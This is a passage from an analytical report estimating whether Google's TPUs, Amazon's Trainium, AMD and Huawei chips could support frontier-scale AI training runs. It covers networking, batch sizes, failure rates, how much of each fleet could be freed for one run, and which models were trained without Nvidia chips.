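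Amazon's nearest equivalent to a pod is the UltraServer. The larger Trainium3 version has 144 chips, equal to about 183 H100e. *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, also lists a version with 64. A switch lets every chip in the server reach every other, and AWS states a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) per chip. This suits expert parallelism, but a group of chips larger than one UltraServer has to use the ordinary network.

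The smaller group becomes a problem when a model no longer fits in its memory. Training takes about 10 bytes per parameter, including the records used to adjust it but not the intermediate results, so a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 10 TB. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), the 144-chip server has 20.7 TB, enough for a full copy. A mixture-of-experts model with 18 trillion parameters would need about 180 TB, or at least nine servers, and frequent exchanges within each copy would have to cross the slower network between servers. A v5p pod has 860 TB, enough for four copies of that model.

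### How much traffic flows between pods

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens would be a run about the size of Grok 4's. In this hypothetical example, the run uses 39 full v5p pods, or about 350,000 chips, at 40% utilization and with a batch of 60 million tokens.

1. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a step takes 6 × 10^12 × 6 × 10^7 = 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The chips sustain 350,000 × 4.59 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the arithmetic takes about 5.6 seconds.
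2. The gradient has 1 trillion numbers of 2 bytes each, or 2 TB. The pods pass partial sums around a ring and then pass the totals around, so each pod sends about twice that amount, 4 TB.
3. A pod can send 8,960 × 6.25 GB/s = 56 TB/s. The exchange therefore takes 4 / 56 = 0.07 seconds.

That is a little over 1% of the step, and some of it adds no time, because chips can send the gradients for some layers while they calculate those for others. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* calculates that, on the v5p, the network between pods keeps up if each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step. In this example, each pod processes about 1.5 million.

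Mixture-of-experts models are more demanding because their gradient covers all the parameters, while the arithmetic depends only on the ones used for each token. If the model had 18 trillion parameters and used 1 trillion for each token, the exchange would take 1.3 seconds, which would add 23% to the step's arithmetic time if the two didn't overlap at all.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that TPU 8t, Google's next training chip, has up to four times the previous generation's bandwidth between pods. It gives limits of more than 134,000 chips on a single network and more than 1 million in one training cluster. AWS says a Trainium3 cluster can have up to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Amazon elsewhere says up to 1 million. These are design figures rather than accounts of actual runs.

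### Fiber between campuses

If the 39 pods are on two campuses, the pods on each campus can first combine their own gradients, so only one 2 TB set has to cross in each direction. The table shows how long that transfer takes for the 1-trillion-parameter model.

| Link between campuses | Time to send 2 TB | Share of a 5.6-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 29% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 3% |
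| 400 terabits per second | 0.04 seconds | 0.7% |

Microsoft says the network joining its AI data centers has a maximum bandwidth of 400 terabits per second (quoted in *multicluster training*), although a single link may have less. Distance adds little delay in this case, because signals in fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer, or about 5 milliseconds each way over 1,000 kilometers.

A company that can build the data centers can afford such links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. The run trains a 72-trillion-parameter model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4 took. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, compared with nearly 5 seconds of arithmetic. The run would be at most 5% slower than at a single site.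 The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Nobody has built this network, and the estimate assumes that engineers can already coordinate the chips within each site. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single campuses because distant sites add points of failure, complicate the software and require more permits. But a run of Grok 4's size would need only two or three sites and a small fraction of that bandwidth.

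### Runs that developers have already split

Google has split its training runs across data centers since at least 2023. It trained Gemini Ultra on pods of 4,096 v4 chips in several data centers, dividing the model within each pod and the training data between pods. It trained the Gemini 2.5 family on several full v5p pods, also in more than one data center, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Training was synchronous, meaning all the pods completed each step together.

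The chips spent 93.4% of the run on calculations. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, so roughly 89% of the run went to steps that advanced the training.

Google did not disclose how many pods it used to train Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI infers 2 to 20 from the model's likely training compute. That many pods would equal about 8,000 to 83,000 H100e. Epoch AI also suspects the pods were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps on one campus. Gemini 2.5 is good evidence that the method works on TPUs, but even 20 pods would be only about half the main threshold of 163,000 H100e.

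Meta has described a larger run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4, up from 16,000 in one building for Llama 3. The network between buildings had roughly a third to an eighth of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to send data at full speed at once. This was enough because only 11.3% of the traffic left a building. Li and colleagues report high utilization but give no figure. If the GPUs were H100s, the run reached about 60% of the main threshold.

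Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center and then split between two about 1,000 kilometers apart. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. The GPUs at each site combined their gradients before sending them to the other site, and sent them in pieces while other calculations continued.

The loss can be much larger if the developer divides the work badly. Li and colleagues tested this on small clusters of H100s and in simulations. With a sixteenth of full bandwidth between clusters, data parallelism was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism for an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model. For a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster, because data parallelism had to move the gradients of every expert. In simulations, the delay of about 200 kilometers of fiber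 slowed training sharply when 1,024 copies of the model exchanged data in a ring.

Nvidia and Meta took their measurements on Nvidia GPUs, so their results are only indirect evidence for TPUs and Trainium. The fiber behaves the same way with any chip, but Amazon would need software that handles long links equally well. A developer could avoid long links by using only New Carlisle, which is large enough.

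### Looser coordination and mixed chips

Developers can also relax the requirement that all chips finish each step together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program regularly collects the changes from the groups that are ready, merges them, and sends back updated parameters. In the experiments, it merged changes to a different part of the model at every step, covering each part once every 24 steps.

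This method works over very slow links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 5 gigabits per second, sending a single 2 TB gradient would take nearly an hour.

The method also makes it easier to mix generations of chips. In an ordinary run, a developer would have to match each pod's share of the batch closely to its speed. Google tested eight groups, half on v5p chips and half on an inference-focused TPU. Their speeds differed by 18%, and Google added an artificial variation of 10%. The chips spent 84% of their time on useful work when every group had to wait for the slowest, and 100% when the groups worked independently. The model from the independent groups scored about as well on benchmarks.

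These tests were much smaller than a frontier run. The mixed-chip test used a 2-billion-parameter model. A larger test, with 5 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/17,000 of the Grok 4 estimate. The results were promising at every size tested, but a developer planning a frontier run today would take less risk with synchronous training on one generation of chips, which for Google would mean Ironwood.

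### The largest useful batch

Adding chips speeds up a run only if each one has enough work in every step. A developer can create more work by enlarging the batch, the text processed in each step, but beyond the *critical batch size*, extra text makes the gradient only slightly more accurate. Each step then uses more compute for nearly the same progress.

Li and colleagues estimate that the critical batch size of recent language models is tens of millions of tokens. Epoch AI, extrapolating from published experiments, finds that this size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text and would reach 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. By the same rule, a run on 80 trillion tokens could use batches of about 220 million, several times the 60 million in the traffic example.

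The batch size limits how many chips can work efficiently. With a mix of data and tensor parallelism, a v5p chip needs about 100 tokens per step for the links inside the pod to keep up, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*. A batch of 60 million tokens could therefore keep up to 600,000 v5p chips (280,000 H100e) busy, and a batch of 220 million could keep up to 2.2 million (about 1 million H100e) busy.

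Even the smaller batch is large enough for a fleet at the main threshold. A fleet at the cautious threshold of 423,000 H100e would need the larger batch or a longer run. The minimum of 100 tokens per chip is probably too high for a frontier model, because it comes from an example with matrices about as wide as those in a 70-billion-parameter model, and wider matrices need fewer tokens per chip. Still, no operator could efficiently use several million H100e on a run of this size, so the fleet totals overstate what one run can use.

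The limit rises for larger runs. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that a three-month run on the GPUs of that time would begin to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the Grok 4 estimate. If batches can grow faster with the amount of training text, as one study found, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

### Failures

The more chips a run uses, the more often one of them breaks. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's software removed the affected block of chips and continued with the rest at about 97% of full speed while the block recovered. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with at least ten minutes if the whole run had to wait for replacements.

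Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated larger runs in which each chip failed once a year on average. At that rate, a run with 150,000 chips would have a failure every three and a half minutes. The table shows the share of chip time that goes to useful work for synchronous training with Google's recovery method and for training with eight independent groups.

| Chips | Synchronous | Eight independent groups |
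|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

Google calls this failure rate aggressive. At that rate, a run on 2 to 20 v5p pods would have about 2 to 20 failures an hour. The Gemini 2.5 run had several an hour, which is consistent with this range, but the range is too wide to confirm the assumed rate.

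Such losses raise the number of chips a run needs, unless the 40% utilization in the yardstick already allows for them. If Google split a run of Grok 4's size between two distant sites, with the 4% loss Nvidia measured and 88% useful time, finishing in 90 days would take 163,000 / (0.96 × 0.88) = 193,000 H100e, or about nine full Ironwood pods instead of eight. With 80% useful time, the cautious threshold rises to 551,000 H100e, or 26 pods instead of 20.

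Failures would be a bigger problem at New Carlisle, because Trainium2 is less than a third as fast as Ironwood, so the same computing power takes more chips. If its chips failed at the simulated rate, a synchronous run of Grok 4's size would need about 310,000 of them, or five of the campus's 18 buildings instead of four. Meeting the cautious threshold would take about 1.05 million chips, or roughly 16 buildings instead of ten. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups would reduce that to 11 buildings, if the method works as well at this scale as in Google's small tests.

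## How much of a fleet could be freed for one run?

A company that can connect enough chips still has to take them from other work. The fleet totals count every chip a company has received, including some that are waiting to be installed. Others run programs for outside customers, process users' requests, or are used for researchers' experiments. Subtracting these groups leaves the number of chips the company could put into a training run with little disruption. It could use more, but it would lose revenue or break commitments.

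### Chips that are not running yet

After delivery, chips still have to be built into servers and installed in a data center. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks. Epoch AI has little other direct evidence, so it assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

Even a short delay between the sale of chips and their operation matters when a fleet is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025. About 16 million of them were running at the end of that year if the delay was one quarter, and only 12 million if it was two.

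Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, with a 90% interval of 55% to 88%. That would be about 2.6 million of its 3.7 million H100e of TPUs. By September 2026 the TPU total had grown to about 7.7 million H100e, but 2 million had shipped in the previous three months. If chips start running one quarter after they ship, 5.7 million would be running, and if they take two quarters, 4.7 million would be.

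The true share could be lower if new hardware has faults. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months. The share could also be higher, because some chips go into service almost immediately while others sit in storage, and in a fast-growing fleet the chips installed quickly add a lot. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in March that the company schedules deliveries so that chips don't wait months for an unfinished building, according to a transcript from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026).

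### How much of Google's compute DeepMind uses

Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute by starting with all the AI chips Google owns, including its Nvidia GPUs, and working down.

| Input, end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs owned | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimate from Broadcom's accounts |
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimate of Google's purchases |
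| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed installation delay |
| Google Cloud's share of compute | 50% | 45–55% | Google's own statement |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess |
| **DeepMind's compute** | **1.58 million H100e** | **1.01–2.55 million** | Result |

Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google Cloud accounts for half of this compute, and DeepMind has a share of that half because Cloud sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. DeepMind's overall share is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or about 1.6 million of the 3.4 million H100e running.

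Google has disclosed only one of these inputs, the split between Cloud and everything else. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Ashkenazi said just over half of the company's machine learning compute would go to Cloud in 2026. Google has not said whether it measures that share in power, money or computing operations.

Some evidence supports the two guesses. Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and it probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. So Google's business customers probably used less than 1 million H100e for Gemini inference, which is under half of what Google Cloud had.

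For the other half, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on shared activities that were mostly AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year and used about 900,000 H100e for it. Google pays less for each H100e, so Epoch AI considers about 1 million H100e for DeepMind's research plausible. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at 40% of all Google's compute, which would be more than 1 million H100e. But that figure is hard to reconcile with Google's own split, because it would leave little compute for Google's other internal uses.

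The 1.6 million also includes Nvidia chips, which a rule that applied only to Nvidia would cover. TPUs made up 75% of Google's fleet. If DeepMind used the same mix, its TPUs came to about 1.2 million H100e. The real figure is probably higher, since Ashkenazi said Google mainly uses TPUs for its own work.

DeepMind's total includes the chips that serve Gemini to users. Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between serving and research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. The table applies that split to DeepMind's TPUs and shows how much of each group a 90-day run would take.

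| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | H100e | Run of Grok 4's size | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 3.73 million | 4% | 11% |
| Running | 2.57 million | 6% | 16% |
| Used by DeepMind | 1.18 million | 14% | 36% |
| Used by DeepMind for research and training, if half | 0.59 million | 28% | 72% |

The compute in the last row is easily enough for a run of Grok 4's size. It is also enough for the larger run, but DeepMind would have to use nearly three quarters of its research compute on it for three months. At the low end of the interval for DeepMind's compute, the last row would be only about 380,000 H100e, and the larger run would take about 100 days even if all other research stopped.

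DeepMind might not need to postpone any experiments for the smaller run. OpenAI used 9.6% of its R&D compute on final runs in 2024. The same share of DeepMind's R&D compute would average 57,000 H100e over a year. If DeepMind used all of that chip time in a single 90-day run, it would equal about 230,000 H100e, more than the 163,000 that a run of Grok 4's size needs.

These numbers have probably grown with the fleet. If 5.7 million H100e of TPUs were running in September 2026 and DeepMind still used 46% of them, it had about 2.6 million H100e. If it used one third, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, it had about 1.9 million.

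### How much Trainium Anthropic could use

Anthropic rents its chips, so the estimate for Anthropic starts from electrical power. Epoch AI takes its figure of 1.4 gigawatts for the end of 2025 from an OpenAI memo to investors. Because the memo describes a competitor, the model uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI then splits the power by chip, assuming that Trainium2 took about 52% of it, mainly because of the size of Project Rainier. Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt, and the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents provide about 977. The weighted average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

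Trainium2 accounts for about 545,000 H100e of this, or 46% of the total. That is more than three times the main threshold and about 1.3 times the cautious one. If Trainium2 used only 35% of the power, the low end of the range, the figure would drop to about 370,000 H100e, below the cautious threshold.

Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a smaller total. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo put its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and paid less for it.

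### Training at night

Serving users takes a large part of this capacity, but demand varies with the time of day. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic was using about 1 million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier in October 2025. Most of the chips ran inference, but in the evening Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day when more users were active.

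Albergotti does not give the size of that portion, but we can work out what a frontier run would require. One million Trainium2 chips equal about 660,000 H100e, so a 90-day run of Grok 4's size would use a quarter of their capacity. Anthropic could use all the chips for six hours a night or half of them for twelve. The larger run would need every chip for more than 15 hours a day, which is too long to fit overnight. With every chip running six hours a night, it would take nearly eight months.

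Rainier was used mostly for inference, while research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's account of the company's finances. Both can be true because Anthropic also had Nvidia chips and TPUs for research, and its inference grew rapidly during the year.

The night shift was also Anthropic's choice, and the company could free more Trainium chips for training by serving users on other hardware. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. Filling Colossus 1 with inference moved from Trainium would free enough Trainium chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A rule that restricted only large training runs on Nvidia chips would not prevent this, because the Nvidia chips would be doing inference.

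### Meta has less room

The same subtractions affect Meta's AMD chips much more. Meta had only about 339,000 H100e of AMD chips running at the end of 2025, and it also uses AI chips to choose the posts and ads people see on its social networks. Epoch AI estimates that about 52% of Meta's running chips go to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, with an interval of 33% to 81%.

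If the division had that same share of the AMD chips, it had about 176,000 H100e, barely above the main threshold. If half of those served users or supported other products, the remaining 88,000 would take five and a half months to complete a run of Grok 4's size. Meta could finish faster by taking chips from its recommendation systems, but those systems help earn over $200 billion a year in advertising revenue. Meta's fleet is large enough for a frontier run only if the company gives that run unusual priority or moves other work to its Nvidia chips.

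### What a run would cost in lost work

A company that takes chips out of service loses whatever it could have earned with them. For the cautious threshold, the chip time is

423,000 H100e × 90 days × 24 hours = 914 million H100e-hours.

The cost then depends on the value of an H100e-hour. Epoch AI converts rental prices from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey to between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour. It puts Google's own cost for TPUs at under $1, because TPUs are cheaper to buy and run, and Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

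Prices at the end of 2026 are much higher. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, starting in October. If the GPUs are Blackwells, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, and the price is roughly $4.50 per H100e per hour.

| Price per H100e-hour | 163,000 H100e for 90 days | 423,000 H100e for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (upper limit for Google's own cost) | $0.35 billion | $0.9 billion |
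| $1.30 (rental, 2025) | $0.46 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $1.60 (rental, 2025) | $0.56 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $4.50 (Google's deal with SpaceX) | $1.6 billion | $4.1 billion |

The SpaceX price is the best guide to what Google would lose today, since Google would have to pay about that much to replace the chips. The $4.1 billion is about a sixth of Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and a little over 2% of the $175 billion to $185 billion that Alphabet planned in February to invest in 2026. Alphabet could afford to lose that much, but the loss might be decisive for a smaller company or one without other income.

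Rental prices may still understate the cost. A company can earn more by selling a model's answers than by renting out the chips that produce them, and customers who lose service may not come back.

### Contracts with cloud customers

Google's contracts limit which chips it can take back. By mid-2026, Google Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in customer commitments, up from $240 billion at the end of 2025. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, published by SemiAnalysis, that Google signed much of its capacity away to DeepMind's competitors on long contracts and has no prospect of getting it back. They estimate that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 through the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the TPUs it rents. Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, can reclaim the compute they sell.

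Even if Google couldn't use any chip assigned to Cloud, including those serving Gemini to businesses, DeepMind's 57% of the other half would have come to about 730,000 H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025. This assumes the same mix of chips as in the whole fleet. The total exceeds both thresholds, though it again includes chips used for consumer inference.

The chips committed to Anthropic also remain available for a frontier run, though not for one of Google's.

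### The contest between Google Cloud and DeepMind

Accounts from 2026 differ on which part of Google gets chips first. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company's first priority in allocating TPUs was what it needed to compete at the frontier (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He added that Google was training Gemini 4 and that the next generation would need much larger base models.

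Two weeks later, after DeepMind's leadership changed, Kan and colleagues concluded that Cloud had won the internal fight for compute. They thought DeepMind had no chance of producing a leading model again.

Pichai rejected that view in an October interview. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that DeepMind's frontier work gets priority for compute and that Cloud gives up short-term revenue as a result. 龙's fuller account, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, reports that Pichai called having enough compute for the frontier non-negotiable. Pichai gave no figure for DeepMind's allocation or the lost revenue, and he had an obvious interest in reassuring researchers and investors.

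Google's behavior partly supports Pichai. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June because demand exceeded capacity. So Google was willing to restrict a large paying customer while it prepared its next model. It released Gemini 4 Argon in the fall, so it found the compute for another large model during the shortage.

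But priority for DeepMind doesn't guarantee chips for every project there. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut their compute in favor of another project, and that he soon left for OpenAI. A frontier run at Google therefore depends on its leaders choosing it over both other research and Cloud's customers.

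## Which leading models have been trained without Nvidia chips?

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and at least one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was among the best in the world when it came out. No other non-Nvidia fleet has as clear a record of training leading models. Anthropic trains Claude on a mix of chips, and the largest known runs on AMD or Huawei chips alone are far below the frontier.

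A completed training run is better evidence than an estimate of capacity, because the chips, the links between them and the software all had to work together for weeks. But to show that one fleet is enough, a leading model has to be trained wholly on that fleet, because a model trained partly on TPUs and partly on Nvidia chips shows only that TPUs can contribute.

### Gemini

The evidence that Google trained its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on TPUs is strong but indirect. The model's card is dated October 13, 2026, in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. In July, Google called Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Frontier work also had priority on Google's TPUs at the time. In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) wrote in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that every generation of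 Gemini runs on TPUs.

For most of the models before it, Google names the hardware in the model's own card or in the card of a close relative:

- **Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash.** Each of the later models builds on the one before, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The series starts with 3.5 Flash. In its card for a robotics model trained on the same data, Google DeepMind (2026) names TPUs as the hardware and refers to the 3.5 Flash card for details, so Google almost certainly trained 3.5 Flash on TPUs too.
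- **Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.** Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names TPUs as the training hardware. For 3.1 Pro, which builds on 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers back to the same document.
- **Gemini 2.5.** The technical report describes the Gemini 2.5 run on several v5p pods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* also names TPUs, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists the software as JAX, Google's library for numerical programs, and Pathways, its system for coordinating many chips.
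- **Gemini 1.0.** Google used a mixture of v4 and v5e chips for the three sizes of this model, and a large fleet of v4 chips for Ultra, the biggest, according to Data Center Dynamics.

"Trained using TPUs" could still mean that other chips were used too, and about a quarter of Google's computing power at the end of 2025 was in Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis reports more explicitly that Google trained Gemini 3 and all earlier versions entirely on TPUs.

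These models have ranked differently at release. Gemini 1.0 was competitive with ChatGPT. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis called Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. By the time Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). TPUs probably didn't hold Google back, since it had taken the lead with them a year earlier.

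### How large were the Gemini runs?

Google does not publish its training compute, and outside estimates cover only the older models. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores and what is known about the hardware. It estimates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro, based on benchmark scores alone, and gives no figure for 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro.

The estimate for Ultra is a tenth of the one for Grok 4 but 2.4 times the one for GPT-4. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, no model released before February 2025 has a higher estimate. If the estimate is right, Ultra, which Google trained without Nvidia chips, was a frontier training run at the time.

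No published figure shows that Google has done a training run of Grok 4's size on TPUs, but Gemini 3 is good evidence that it could. Google released the model four months after Grok 4, and SemiAnalysis ranked it above every other model except possibly Opus 4.5. Either Google used about as much compute as xAI, which means TPUs have already handled a run of that size, or it needed less, which means a developer can reach the frontier with fewer chips than the main threshold of 163,000 H100e. Either possibility strengthens the objection to Nvidia-only coverage.

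SemiAnalysis also stresses that pretraining a frontier model is the hardest job for AI hardware. It contrasts Google, which had succeeded at this, with OpenAI, which at the time of writing had not completed a widely deployed full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o in May 2024.

### Claude and the mixed runs

According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic trained its 4.5 generation of Sonnet and Opus models on several types of hardware, including TPUs. When Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use more TPUs, it said its strategy relied on three platforms (Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs) and called Amazon its primary training partner. Ibarra and colleagues say Anthropic uses its million or more TPUs mainly for training.

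Anthropic hasn't published how it divides the work among its chips, so "several types of hardware" could describe quite different arrangements. Anthropic might pretrain a model on one kind of chip and do the reinforcement learning on another, or train Sonnet on one and Opus on another. It is less likely to spread a single pretraining run over all three, because the fast chips would wait for the slow ones and the software would have to work identically on each. If Anthropic did all the pretraining of a leading model on Trainium, then Trainium has already passed the hardest part of the test.

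A shortage of any one type of chip probably didn't force Anthropic to mix types. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26. A 90-day run of that size would take about 50,000 Trainium2 chips, fewer than one building at New Carlisle holds. SemiAnalysis attributes the mix to Anthropic's wish to depend less on Nvidia.

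Amazon's first Nova models, released in December 2024, are not a clear example of training without Nvidia chips either, because Amazon listed Nvidia A100s and H100s alongside its own Trainium1 chips in the models' technical report.

### AMD

The best-known model trained wholly on AMD hardware is ZAYA1, which the American startup Zyphra released in November 2025. Zyphra used 1,024 MI300X chips in a cluster built with IBM, equal to about 1,350 H100e. ZAYA1 has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only about 760 million of them for each token, and Zyphra trained it on about 14 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining took

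6 × 7.6 × 10^8 × 1.4 × 10^13 = 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 1/7,800 of the estimate for Grok 4.

An older AMD run was larger. The University of Turku and Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD later bought, trained a 34-billion-parameter model called Poro on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 of AMD's earlier MI250X chips. The training used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, 1/2,400 of Grok 4's total. Meta or another large buyer may have done bigger runs on AMD chips without announcing them, but every publicly known AMD run used less than a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run.

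SemiAnalysis gives a reason to expect lower utilization on AMD's chips. In tests of only large matrix multiplications, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their advertised peak speed, Blackwell reached 70-something percent, and AMD's MI300 series reached between 50% and 70%. A Hopper chip at 40% utilization in a training run is therefore running at half its test speed. An MI300 running at half its test speed would reach only 25% to 35% utilization, so the pessimistic 25% used earlier for AMD is plausible.

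### Huawei

Huawei has come much closer to the frontier than AMD. In 2025, it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The six-FLOP rule gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10^25. This is about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, and 1/45 of the estimate for Grok 4. Huawei then trained a mixture-of-experts version on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported 30% utilization, at the low end of the normal range for large runs.

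Developers outside Huawei have had mixed results. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model on Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to use them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The reported problems were unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

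Z.ai had more success in January 2026 with GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips. Training an image generator is a much easier test. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it found no image generators.

### Grading the record

The table grades each fleet by the best run on public record.

| Fleet | Best example | Training compute | Grade |
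|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Gemini 3 Pro, wholly on TPUs | Not public; 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Frontier run shown |
| Amazon's Trainium | Claude models, partly on Trainium | About 10^26 FLOP or less for most, on all chips together | Frontier run likely, but mixed with other chips |
| Huawei's Ascend | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Only smaller runs shown |
| AMD's Instinct | Poro and ZAYA1 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP and 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Only much smaller runs shown |

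The grade for TPUs applies to Google's use of them. Anthropic's use of TPUs gets the same grade as its use of Trainium, because its 4.5 models are the best evidence for both.

### The work of moving to another chip

A developer cannot simply copy its training program from one kind of chip to another. Most developers write models in PyTorch, an open-source library that relies on lower layers of software to run them. A *compiler* translates the model into instructions for the chip. *Kernels* are short, hand-tuned programs for the operations that take the most time. Other software moves data between chips. Nvidia's version of these layers, CUDA, has had many more outside users than any competitor's. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) calls this software and its developer community Nvidia's historical moat.

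Google has been trying to make the move to TPUs easier. Its earlier system for running PyTorch inference on TPUs translated each operation into JAX, which caused problems. The replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold on AI* that Google unveiled it in October 2026.

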